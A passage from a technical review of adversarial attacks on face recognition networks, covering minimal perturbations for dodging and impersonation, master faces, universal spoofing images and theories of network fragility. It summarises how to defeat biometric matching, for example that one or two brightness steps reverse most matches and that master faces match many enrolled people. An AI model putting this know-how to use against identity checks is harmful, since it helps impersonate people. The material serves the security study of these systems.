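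| ArcFace | 99.5 | 43.8 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| ResNet50 | 99.7 | 40.3 | 2.64 | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.05 |
| Softmax-IR | 99.6 | 43.6 | 2.36 | 1.66 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| CosFace-IR | 99.7 | 43.6 | 2.45 | 1.78 | 1.27 | 1.09 |

Across all fifteen networks, the iterated medians ranged from 1.06 to 1.78 steps for dodging and from 0.77 to 1.41 for impersonation. The largest is 0.7% of the brightness range. Since half the pairs needed no more than the median, someone who knows the parameters and has a budget of 2 steps could reverse at least half of the genuine pairs and half of the impostor pairs on every network. The networks' worst-case accuracy at that budget is therefore 50% or less, although their ordinary accuracy is above 98%.

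Some of the medians are less than one whole step, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. Yang and colleagues presumably gave the networks unrounded numbers. Saving the changed image would round those numbers, and the minimum change in a real file would then usually be 1 or 2 steps.

These results are consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that face recognition tolerates random noise. By the straight-line estimate, their strongest Gaussian noise, at 97 brightness steps, moves the score about as far as an aligned perturbation of 97 / 155, or 0.63 steps. That is well below the ArcFace medians of 1.53 and 1.20. The estimate is very rough, because a straight line is unreliable over 97 steps and the two groups may have tested different ArcFace networks. But it shows how one network can classify most pairs correctly under heavy noise and still fail after an aligned change of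 one or two steps.

The table also shows that the score is not exactly linear within the budget. The one-step method needed a larger budget than the iterative method on all fifteen networks, for both dodging and impersonation, whereas with an exactly linear score one step would have been enough to find the best perturbation. The excess was 9% in the mildest case and 66% for dodging on ResNet50, where iteration lowered the median from 2.64 to 1.59. The straight-line approximation is therefore a useful guide for the first step or so, but even at that distance it misses a good deal.

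#### Why the true minimum may be smaller

Each of these medians depends on the method used to find it. The iterated method follows the slope from one starting point and can miss a smaller change that reverses the match, so the reported minimum is only an upper bound on the true one.

Yang and colleagues' own results under the Euclidean norm confirm that the iterated method can miss smaller changes. There they also used a method by Carlini and Wagner, which makes the size of the change part of what it minimises. For dodging, with τ for the distance threshold, it minimises

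‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(τ − D(x′, r), 0)

The second term is a penalty that becomes zero once the distance reaches the threshold, and the constant c sets its weight. On every network, this method found changes about 2% to 9% smaller than those the iterated method found. Its median RMS change ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 steps for dodging and from 0.39 to 0.71 steps for impersonation.

Two different methods agree closely, so it is less likely that both are far from the true minimum, though they still could be. The direction of any error matters more here than its size, because a better search could only make these networks look more fragile.

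#### Accuracy, architecture and loss

Yang and colleagues conclude that the accuracy gains from losses such as ArcFace's have not substantially improved robustness. They are right that any improvement is small. The more accurate networks in their table did tend to need slightly larger changes to fool them, with a correlation of about 0.7 for dodging and 0.3 for impersonation, but the most and least fragile networks differ by less than one brightness step. The more accurate networks also tend to be larger.

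They also conclude that architecture matters more than the loss, and that larger networks resist better. For dodging, their medians support the conclusion about architecture. The medians range from 1.17 to 1.78 across eight networks with different architectures and the same loss, LMCL, but only from 1.41 to 1.78 across five networks with the same architecture and different reported losses. For impersonation, however, the medians vary more across losses (0.92 to 1.41) than across architectures (0.77 to 1.09).

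Even these comparisons may reflect incidental differences in training. Of the five networks with the same architecture, one used the AM-Softmax loss and another used LMCL, which Yang and colleagues note has the same formula. Yet their dodging medians were 1.41 and 1.78, as far apart as any two of the five. Something other than the architecture and the loss formula, perhaps the margin or another training setting, made as much difference as changing the loss. The benchmark cannot separate these influences well because it has only one trained network per combination.

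#### Dodging against impersonation

In these white-box medians, impersonation took a smaller change than dodging on fourteen of the fifteen networks. The exception was FaceNet, where impersonation took 1.31 steps and dodging took 1.17. When the attacker knows the parameters, the position of the threshold probably explains why impersonation usually took less, because impostor scores often lie closer to the threshold than genuine scores do. In the benchmark's summary, the researchers describe impersonation as harder, as one might expect, since looking like nobody in particular seems easier than looking like one specific person. That description may better fit their tests on unseen systems.

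This also means the comparison could give a different result at another threshold. Yang and colleagues used the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on LFW. At the stricter threshold needed for one false match in a million, the straight-line estimate implies that impersonation would require a larger change and dodging a smaller one.

### Newer networks

Later work has repeated the finding on similar networks. *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) tested MobileFace, which also appears in the table above, with budgets of 4 and 8 steps. A variant of the iterated method that averages the gradient over successive iterations made 99.17% of genuine pairs fail to match and every impostor pair match. These rates are unsurprising, since half the pairs reverse at about 1.4 steps or less.

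These methods also remain standard for testing newer defences. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition whose training images came from ten methods, five of them variants of the iterated sign method. The organisers made their adversarial examples on one ArcFace model and used them to test other models, so the competition measures how well such changes carry over to unseen networks, but not the smallest change that would defeat any of them.

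A different architecture might respond differently. Many recent networks are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them at every stage. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, tested three face recognition transformers and seven convolutional networks. Their changes were large and plainly visible because they were studying face paint that protects people from recognition in public. They again used the gradient to lower the match score, but they adjusted the width, angle and colours of a pattern of stripes or chevrons instead of 37,632 pixel values, and they used a single pattern for all faces.

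The researchers computed patterns from the gradients of two networks trained on the same data, a convolutional network called IResNet50 and a transformer called TransFace. The table gives the share of LFW faces that each network still recognised under the pattern made from its gradient.

| Pattern | IResNet50 | TransFace |
|---|---|---|
| Chevrons, any colours | 64.4% | 46.6% |
| Stripes, any colours | 83.3% | 48.8% |
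| Chevrons, restricted colours | 84.5% | 95.7% |
| Stripes, restricted colours | 88.6% | 89.7% |

TransFace did much worse when the colours were unrestricted and somewhat better when they were restricted. The better results may partly reflect a weak search, because restricted-colour chevrons computed for FaceNet reduced TransFace to 70.8%, while the pattern made for TransFace itself left it at 95.7%. When each model is judged by the most damaging pattern from any source, TransFace recognised fewer faces than IResNet50 in all four settings. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe the performance of their patterns against transformers as mixed, and on these figures the transformer has no general advantage.

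Experiments on everyday images gave similar results. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) summarises a 2021 study in which Bai and colleagues compared a transformer called DeiT-S with a convolutional network of similar size, using the same training recipe for both. The two were indistinguishable in their robustness to adversarial examples, and earlier reports of an advantage for transformers seem to have come from differences in training. In *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026), an undefended DeiT-S scored an average of only about 1% over three training runs against a version of the iterated method.

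These experiments make it unlikely that replacing the convolutional network with a transformer is enough to remove the weakness. They do not show how many brightness steps a face recognition transformer can withstand, because the face paint was clearly visible and the small perturbations were tested on classifiers of everyday images.

### Some people are easier to confuse than others

A median hides large differences between pairs. According to the straight-line estimate, the change needed to reverse a pair's result depends on how far its score is from the threshold and how steeply the score changes with the image. Two different people whom the network already scores as similar should need a smaller change.

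Li and colleagues measured such differences for impersonation. Their network, VGG-Face, classified each face as one of 2,622 celebrities instead of comparing pairs, so an attempt succeeded only if the network ranked the intended target above all the others. The researchers applied the iterated method to a photograph until the attempt succeeded, then recorded the RMS change. For one man's photograph, passing as one target required a change of 0.88 steps, a second required 1.65 and a third required 2.26. The last figure is above the level they considered easy to notice.

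The differences between attackers were just as large. With a limit of 2 steps, a photograph of a young white woman could pass as 58% of the other people in the collection. A young Asian man's photograph could pass as 17.7%, and a young Indian man's as 6.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that the woman could pass as more people because most of the collection is white, so more of the targets resembled her.

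They then compared groups of people they had labelled by hand, keeping only those whose labels they all agreed on. The attackers were always young white men. When the targets were also young white men, 25.65% of attempts succeeded within 1.5 steps, compared with 10.4% for random pairs from the whole collection. Within 2 steps, about 40% succeeded when the target was a young white woman or an old white man, and 31.85% when the target was a young black man.

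The experiment does not establish Li and colleagues' inference that VGG-Face relies more on colour than on shape or texture. The groups' faces differ in more than skin colour, and the network was trained on far fewer black faces, which could have affected where it places them. The group comparison also included no black attackers, so it is unknown whether impersonation is equally difficult in the other direction. The evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that resemblance makes impersonation easier, which also fits the uneven false match rates that Grother reports for ordinary photographs.

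Li and colleagues conclude overall that an arbitrary person cannot easily pass as an arbitrary target without visible changes. This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who needed a median RMS change of 0.71 steps or less for impersonation. Part of the difference comes from the task. A pair matcher accepts an impostor as soon as the score passes a threshold, whereas in VGG-Face the target must also score higher than 2,621 other identities, including the attacker's own. Li and colleagues also rounded the perturbation to whole brightness steps as they went and stopped at the first success, without searching for a smaller change that would work.

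The result also depends on the limit. Raising it from 1.5 to 2 brightness steps increased the success rate for impersonation by a randomly chosen person from 10.4% to 39.9%. The researchers chose both limits by looking at pictures.

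## Why comparing learned features is easy to fool

In the white-box tests by Yang and colleagues, a typical pair of strangers became a match after a change of about one brightness step. Part of the reason may lie in the decision rule, which compares two embeddings and ignores everything else about the images. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The decision depends only on two embeddings and a threshold.
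2. Many different images have nearly the same embedding.
3. Nothing checks that an embedding came from an ordinary photograph of a face.
4. Developers set the threshold using natural pairs, meaning photographs that nobody altered to affect the result.
5. Therefore, someone who can choose the image can obtain a false match, however low the measured false match rate is.

These premises show at most that such images exist. Whether one lies within a few brightness steps of any given photograph depends on how fast the embedding changes with the image, which the decision rule does not determine.

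### How well the premises hold up

The matcher is built to compare only embeddings, but a complete product usually has other parts. *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020) recommends adding a presentation attack detector, which looks for signs that a picture or a mask is in front of the camera instead of a person. Such a detector may not help if the altered image reaches the system as a file.

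Many images share nearly the same embedding because an image contains far more numbers than its embedding does. Near any given image, the 512 numbers of the embedding change almost linearly with the 37,632 brightness values. Keeping all 512 fixed imposes 512 conditions, which leaves at least 37,120 independent directions in which the image can change while the embedding stays nearly the same. Face recognition needs different images to share similar embeddings, because photographs of one person in different light should match. This is a problem only if some of the images that match do not show that person. *Face Reconstruction Transfer Attack as Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes how a face generator can produce new pictures whose embeddings closely resemble a given one, but those pictures may look like the person too. Altered photographs of other people are better evidence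 of the problem, and several experiments below use them.

The matcher also treats every point on the sphere alike, whatever image produced it. The best objection is that some points may be out of reach for any picture that passes as a face. Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, studied the embeddings of Dlib, a public face recognition system. They found nine points that together matched about 92% of the 5,749 people in LFW. They then trained a network to turn embeddings into pictures. It worked well on embeddings of real photographs, but the face detector accepted only two of the nine pictures made from these points, and the best of them matched about 2% of people. The detector therefore acted as an accidental check, but the picture-making network was small and produced only 64-by-64-pixel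 images, so a better one might have reached the points.

Thresholds do normally come from natural pairs, but they need not be the same for every input. Inuma, Otsuka and Imai (2009), in *Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems*, propose a separate threshold for each. Let P_s(x) be the share of the population whose embeddings lie within a distance x of the input s. The threshold is the largest distance at which this share stays below a chosen limit δ:

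τ_s = max { x : P_s(x) < δ }

An input in a crowded region gets a stricter threshold, so no input can match a share δ or more of the population. The proof assumes exact knowledge of P_s for every possible input, which nobody has. The method protects only against images that match many people. An image steered towards one person's embedding has about as many neighbours as that person's own photographs, so it would get about the same threshold.

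### In what sense a match is probabilistic

The same two images normally produce the same embeddings, score and match decision every time. The error rate is probabilistic because it measures how often decisions are wrong across many pairs that arise in the same way as the test pairs.

Some commercial services return a "confidence" between 0 and 1, which is easy to mistake for the probability that two pictures show the same person. The formulas are secret, but Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, follow earlier work in approximating them by an S-shaped function of the cosine:

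confidence ≈ b + L / (1 + exp(−k (cos θ − d)))

The constants b, L, k and d come from fitting the curve to pairs of photographs. The curve always rises with the cosine, so it ranks pairs in the same order as the cosine does and adds no information about them.

The actual probability also depends on how common genuine pairs are. If a share p of all comparisons are genuine, then

P(same person, given a match) = p (1 − FNMR) / [ p (1 − FNMR) + (1 − p) FMR ]

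where FMR and FNMR are the false match and false non-match rates. Suppose these are 0.1% and 1%. If half of the comparisons are genuine, as might happen at a door, 99.9% of matches are correct. If only one comparison in 10,000 is genuine, as in a search, 9% are. The two pictures and their score could be identical in both cases.

If somebody chose the image to produce a match, neither percentage applies. Inuma and colleagues make the difference precise. For an input w, let A(w) be the share of other people whom it matches:

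false match rate = average of A(w) over people's own samples

wolf attack probability = maximum of A(w) over all possible inputs

In biometrics, a "wolf" is an input that matches unusually many people. Suppose one person in a population of two million matches everybody else, and no other two people match. Of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, n − 1 are false matches, so the false match rate is 2/n, or one in a million. The wolf attack probability is 100%, because that one person is accepted as anyone they claim to be.

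The average false match rate limits how many people's own faces can match many others. If the average is one in a million, at most one person in 1,000 can match more than one in 1,000 of the others. The average sets no limit for altered or artificial images, because they were not included in it. The wolf attack probability assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's face, so it does not cover one who has the victim's photograph and can target that face directly.

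### Small regions that are close by

Geometry shows how a match can be nearly impossible to hit by chance and still easy to reach on purpose. In 512 dimensions, the share of the sphere within an angle θ of a given point is

share(θ) = ∫₀^θ sin⁵¹⁰φ dφ / ∫₀^π sin⁵¹⁰φ dφ

At ArcFace's threshold of 73.5 degrees, the chance that a random embedding matches the target is about 3 in 100 billion. It is this small because nearly all points on the sphere are close to 90 degrees from the target. But a stranger's embedding at 90 degrees is only 16.5 degrees outside the acceptance region, so someone who moves it straight towards the target crosses the boundary after less than a fifth of the way.

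Real embeddings are not spread evenly over the sphere, so false matches are far more common than the formula predicts. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) used six networks published between 2019 and 2021, and gives a distance of 1.18, or 72.3 degrees, as the threshold at which one impostor pair in 1,000 matches. If embeddings were evenly spread, about one pair in a trillion would be that close, so strangers match about a billion times as often as predicted. Some of the excess presumably comes from people who look alike.

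### Why impersonation can take less change than dodging

The angles may also explain why impersonation took a smaller change than dodging on fourteen of Yang and colleagues' fifteen networks. A genuine pair with a cosine of 0.7 is 45.6 degrees apart, so it must move about 28 degrees to fail at a threshold of 73.5 degrees. A stranger at 90 degrees must move only 16.5 degrees to pass. If a brightness step always moved the embedding by the same angle, dodging would take 1.7 times as large a change as impersonation. The measured difference for ArcFace was in the same direction but smaller. Its iterated medians were 1.53 steps for dodging and 1.20 for impersonation, a ratio of 1.3.

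It also predicts that dodging will be easier than impersonation if the threshold is strict enough. The strictest threshold in the benchmark is a squared distance of 1.083, or 62.7 degrees, for a network called AM-IR. At that threshold, the stranger would have to move 27.3 degrees to match, and the genuine pair only 17.1 degrees to stop matching. But impersonation was still clearly easier, taking a median of 0.92 steps compared with 1.41 for dodging.

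The other fourteen networks fit the account much better. Among them, dodging tends to need a larger change relative to impersonation when the threshold is looser. The correlation is about 0.89, but it falls to about 0.59 if AM-IR is included. FaceNet, the only network on which dodging was easier than impersonation, has the second-strictest threshold, at 65.1 degrees.

The benchmark doesn't explain the exception. The assumed starting angles of 90 and 45.6 degrees may be wrong for AM-IR. Yang and colleagues gave each network the threshold that worked best for it on LFW, so a strict threshold may only mean that a network places all faces closer together, including those of strangers. A brightness step might also turn AM-IR's embeddings further towards a chosen stranger than away from the same person. The threshold still appears to explain much of the asymmetry, but converting an angle into brightness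 steps requires knowing how far each step turns a given network's embeddings.

### Steering an embedding to a chosen place

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, tested whether they could move the embedding of one person's photograph to a target of their choice. For a target t, they lowered

½ ‖t − f(x)‖²

by following its gradient, with the most affected brightness value moving one step at a time. They stopped when the image matched the target, and counted the attempt as a failure if it took more than 500 steps.

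The network was VGG-Face, used here to produce features as well as to classify. For each of 2,622 celebrities, the target was the average embedding of up to 50 photographs. The researchers started from photographs of twelve other celebrities or members of the same group, six of whom were in the network's training collection. They set the threshold so that one impostor comparison in 1,000 would match, which required a cosine of about 0.846, or an angle of 32 degrees. All of the roughly 31,000 attempts succeeded, whether the system compared embeddings by cosine or by Euclidean distance. People from the training collection were neither easier nor harder to disguise.

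When the researchers attacked VGG-Face as a classifier, about 98.4% of attempts succeeded, and most failures involved the same 40 or so targets. They conclude that comparing features is easier to fool than classification, but the experiment supports this only at fairly loose thresholds. Classification was harder to attack because the target had to outscore every other identity, whereas an unaltered photograph would pass the feature matcher's threshold for two or three of the 2,622 targets by chance.

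Rozsa and colleagues measured how visible their changes to the images were with a similarity index, where 1 means identical. With cosine matching, the average scores for the six people from outside the training collection ranged from 0.989 to 0.996. The index doesn't directly test whether people would notice the changes, and the researchers set no fixed limit on the size of the changes. They expect their method to work at stricter thresholds too, but leave open whether the changes would still be hard to see.

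A perturbation of this kind is tailored to one photograph. Li and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that would make several photographs of the same man pass as the same target. The RMS change was 1.75 brightness steps for one photograph, 3.60 for two and 7.89 for three. They considered a change of about 2 easy to notice.

### One photograph that matches many people

An altered photograph can also match many people at once. In *Universal Adversarial Spoofing Attacks against Face Recognition*, Amada, Liew and colleagues (2021) studied attacks at enrolment, where someone registers a slightly altered photograph of himself and other people can then pass the check against it. They altered an ordinary photograph to reduce the average distance between its embedding and those of a large group of people, changing no brightness value by more than 10 steps. They then counted matches with people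 whose images had not been used to make the alteration. The table gives the share of 1,549 LFW test images that matched, averaged over five starting photographs.

| Network | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6.3% | 34% |
| VGG2 | 6.6% | 99% |
| SphereFace | 6.7% | 58% |
| InsightFace | 5.7% | 25% |

One image can match nearly everybody even when most strangers do not match one another. Suppose that every embedding has a cosine of 0.3 with some common direction and is otherwise random, and that the system matches two embeddings if they are within 73.5 degrees of each other. Two strangers then have an average cosine of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or about 85 degrees, and fewer than one pair in a million match. But an image whose embedding lies in the common direction is only 72.5 degrees from everyone, so it matches the whole population. The system would still pass a very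 demanding test of its false match rate.

Amada and colleagues did not look for such a common direction, but they remark that the embeddings seem more "concentrated" than the size of the space would suggest. Their results do not show what would happen at a false match rate of one in a million, because they used the threshold at which the two error rates are equal. That threshold is so loose that the unaltered photographs already matched about 6% of strangers. The alteration increased this share about fourfold on InsightFace, which used the ArcFace loss.

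The altered images were also specific to the network they were made on. Images made on InsightFace matched at most 10% of people on SphereFace, where unaltered photographs already matched 7% to 11%, so the alterations had little or no benefit. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) likewise criticises such attacks because differences between the network used to make an image and the network attacked limit how universal the image can be.

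### Master faces

A master face is an artificial face that matches many people without being an altered photograph of anyone. Shmelkin and colleagues searched for such faces with StyleGAN. They repeatedly generated candidates, kept those that matched the most people and varied them, so they did not need the gradient of the recognition network. They ran the search on 4,038 people from LFW and tested the resulting faces on the other 1,711, mostly at thresholds with a false match rate of about one in 1,000.

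The best single face from the method matched 21.6% of the test group on Dlib, 17.6% on SphereFace and 16.6% on FaceNet. An ordinary stranger should match about 0.1%. Even a random search through generated faces found some that matched 5% to 10%. Sets of nine faces matched 44% to 64% of the people in LFW, but these figures are less reliable because the search used the same people as the test. A later version of the work, *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), extended the method to six systems for ordinary photographs and two for three-dimensional scans. One artificial scan matched over 32% of the people in a collection of three-dimensional scans.

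*Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021) suggests that master faces come from dense regions of the embedding space. Shmelkin and colleagues, whose master faces tended to be old, offer a compatible explanation. They say older white men are common in LFW and vary less than younger ones, so one face can match a larger share of them. Terhörst and colleagues object that people in such a dense cluster would already match one another, so the weakness would belong to networks that separate those people poorly.

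They tested this objection by trying the published master faces on their six newer networks and three collections of photographs. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the faces matched on average between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, about as many as ordinary strangers would. The 0.31% is doubtful because the figure in the same results for that case at a looser threshold, which should produce more matches, is only 0.19%. The faces did no better on LFW, even though their makers had used much of it in the search, so the failure came from changing the network rather than the people.

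*Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that simple linear maps can substantially align the embeddings of different networks. Even so, a master face for one network may not work on another, because networks whose embeddings align on ordinary photographs can still place an artificial face differently. Terhörst and colleagues showed that the old master faces do not carry over to the newer networks, but they did not search for new ones on those networks, which may have master faces of their own.

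They argue theoretically that such faces would be harmless if a network separated everyone perfectly. They calculated how many well-separated people the sphere can hold and how many of them a single face could match. In high dimensions, the second number becomes a negligible fraction of the first. The calculation extrapolates from dimensions between 3 and 10, and they recommend it only as a rough estimate. Even a negligible fraction can still be a lot of people. By their formula, one face could match about 4.5 million well-separated people at a distance threshold of 1.18 in 512 dimensions, which is more than many galleries contain. How many real people it would match depends on where their embeddings lie.

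Paik and colleagues searched for faces that would match many people in newer systems. They treated the task as choosing a few points on the sphere that cover as many embeddings as possible, then made faces to fit those points. Their attacker can buy access to the same commercial service that the target system uses, but knows nothing about the enrolled person and gets between 5 and 30 tries. The faces succeeded 2.0 to 8.2 times as often as ordinary strangers with the same number of tries at a false match rate of one in 10,000, and 1.8 to 9.5 times as often at one in 100,000.

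These success rates are low in absolute terms. Thirty ordinary strangers would together have about a 0.3% chance of a match at the looser setting and 0.03% at the stricter one. The largest improvement would raise these chances to at most about 2.5% and 0.3%. But anyone who estimates the risk from the false match rate alone could underestimate it by a factor of up to 9.5.

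## Competing explanations of the fragility

Networks that recognise digits, animals and everyday objects also fail on tiny, deliberately chosen changes, although they do not compare embeddings. The comparison rule can therefore explain only part of the fragility of face matching. Researchers have proposed several more general causes, but their experiments mostly used digits or everyday images, which leaves open how well each explanation fits faces.

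### The first experiments

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples". For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network f give that label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l

An exact solution is usually too hard to compute, so the researchers used an approximate search. It found a barely visible change for every image they tried. On AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs of objects, the average RMS change over 64 images was about 1.7 brightness steps.

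The altered images also fooled other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. When they altered images to fool one network, with an RMS change of a tenth of the brightness range, the other network misclassified 43% of them, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size. Because the two networks shared no training images, chance features of one training run cannot fully explain the errors.

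Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the errors might lie in tiny pockets that are too rare to turn up in a test but close to every image, just as there are rational numbers close to every real number. The rule with the spikes has errors of this kind. But this does not explain why training would create such pockets, or why two networks would have them in the same places.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" calculates an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can amplify a change in its input. Multiplied together, the limits for the eight layers allow a change to grow about 790,000-fold. This does not prove that the network is fragile, because the actual growth may be much smaller, although a small enough limit would have proved that the network is stable.

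### Many small effects that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that networks are fragile because they are too linear. Its premise is that near an ordinary image, a network's output changes almost in proportion to its input. Tiny changes that push the output in the same direction then add up, which is the arithmetic behind the factor of 155. The premise is supported by the fact that developers favour nearly linear operations, which make networks easier to train.

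If this explanation is right, simple linear classifiers should be fragile too, and errors should fill broad regions in the direction of the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues found both. One gradient step raised a linear classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99% at telling threes from sevens. In a deep network, errors continued over a wide range of step sizes once the image had changed enough. However, the changes to the digits were large. Each pixel could change by a quarter of the brightness range, or about 64 levels, whereas face networks fail after changes of one or two levels.

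Linearity could also explain why networks share errors, since models trained on the same task may learn similar weights. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. When the deep network was instead compared with a strongly nonlinear model, which responds only near stored examples, the figure was 54.3%. The nonlinear model still misread 55.4% of digits altered to fool it, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%.

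#### Why some linear models are not fragile

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) presents a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. It classifies images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. Training gives the pixels in the left half weights near zero and those in the right half equal weights.

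The smallest change under the maximum norm that reaches the boundary between the classes shifts each of the 5,000 pixels on the right by 127.5 steps, half the brightness range. This turns those pixels mid-grey, and a person would not know which class the image belongs to either. The classifier is linear and has thousands of inputs, but it is not fragile, because it relies on pixels that differ greatly between the classes. Linearity makes small effects add up, but a model is fragile only if it also puts much of its weight on small differences.

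Adding pixels does not necessarily make a linear model more fragile. Tanay and Griffin enlarged the digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both had an error rate of 2.7%, and both misclassified 99% of digits only when the RMS change reached about 0.16 of the brightness range. More pixels increase both the effect of the perturbation and the evidence for the right answer.

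Tanay and Griffin propose that fragility arises when the boundary between two classes tilts until it runs close to the data. Tilting along a direction in which the images hardly vary barely reduces accuracy. In one of their examples, the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of decisions, but by their formulas it reduces the distance from the boundary to the centre of each class to about a sixth.

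Such tilting appeared in an experiment where a classifier was allowed to overfit, which means fitting accidents of its training images. In the experiment, 5% of the half-black and half-white images were replaced with pure noise, and the classifier was forced to label all of them correctly. Its weights turned 87 degrees away from the direction between the two class averages, and barely visible changes could fool it. With a moderate penalty on large weights, the deviation was only about 3 degrees.

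They suspected that deep networks are fragile for the same reason. But overfitting alone does not easily explain why networks trained on different images share errors. The idea that the decision boundary comes too close just outside the range of natural images is also incomplete. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites a study by Stutz and colleagues that found adversarial examples within that range as well. Pérez and colleagues reversed matches using realistic generated faces, which suggests the same.

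#### How linear the networks are

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity premise directly. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at their edges, and the paper computes exactly which pieces a straight line through image space crosses. An image and its version altered by a gradient-sign step lay on different pieces, and the line between them crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

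This rules out the strict version of the linear explanation, in which the original and changed images lie on the same linear piece of the network's function. A score can still rise fairly steadily across many pieces if their slopes are similar. Yang and colleagues' face networks seem to behave this way, since a single gradient step could reverse a match, though it required a larger change to the image than many small steps did. Linearity is therefore a fair description of how the changes work on faces, but it does not explain why the networks give weight to such faint differences.

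### Patterns that predict the answer but are easy to reverse

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks use faint differences because those differences are informative. Training rewards anything that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it. If some useful patterns are so faint that a small change can reverse them, a network will still learn them, and relying on them makes it fragile.

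They define a feature as any function g that turns an image into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst allowed change δ:

useful: E[ y · g(x) ] > 0

robustly useful: E[ min over δ of y · g(x + δ) ] > 0

An invented example shows how a classifier can be accurate and tolerant of random noise but still fail on a slight change. Suppose 10,000 pixels are on average one brightness step brighter than mid-grey in one class and one step darker in the other, while each varies independently with a standard deviation of 20 steps. A single pixel barely separates the classes. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 20 / √10,000 = 0.2 steps, so a classifier that uses it is wrong about once in 3.5 million images. Adding independent random noise with a standard deviation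 of 20 steps to each pixel raises the error rate only to about one in 5,000. Yet moving every pixel by two steps in the wrong direction, a change few people would notice, shifts the average to the value expected for the other class, and the classifier fails.

#### Training on images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such patterns. They took a network trained in the ordinary way and altered each training image slightly until the network assigned it to another class. They then labelled each image with its new class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

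In one version, each image received a new label chosen at random. In the other, the new label followed a fixed rule, so that every dog image was labeled a cat, for example. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and from a version of the larger ImageNet collection with fewer classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
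|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result from the fixed rule is more telling, because a network that had learned only what dogs visibly look like would call every ordinary dog a cat and score close to zero. The 43.7% must therefore come from something in the alterations that also helps the network classify unaltered images.

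The same idea predicts which networks will share errors. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images relabelled by the fixed rule. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

#### The replies

*Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh's reply and one of several published in the journal Distill, shows that the alterations might add a little of the new class's visible appearance, which a network could then learn. This applies when the labels are random. With the fixed rule, the visible appearance points to the wrong class, so leakage cannot easily explain the 43.7%.

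Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled by another model, and it too did well on the original test. He concludes that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of learning from another model's errors. This weakens the argument that the test score shows there are fragile patterns in the images, because the wrong labels themselves may carry information about what the first model learned. But Ilyas and colleagues assigned the new labels at random or by a rule, so information about the first model had to come through the alterations to the images.

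Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that do not rely on patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues report that his examples did not fool other networks and that a new network could not learn to classify well from them. They accept that fragility may have other sources. Patterns that are useful but fragile are therefore enough to make a network fragile, but a network can also be fragile without them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise separates examples that exploit such patterns from "adversarial bugs".

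*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a stricter test. If fragile patterns are as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, and not just the labels of one task. The paper concludes that they fail this test. This matters for face recognition because a network has to match people it never saw in training, and a pattern that only separates the people in the training set would be of little use for that.

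### Geometry in many dimensions

According to another group of explanations, the number of dimensions makes nearby errors hard or impossible to avoid. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), by Gilmer and colleagues, studies this with artificial data. Each point lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to decide which. The researchers can vary the number of dimensions, and they know the right answer for every point.

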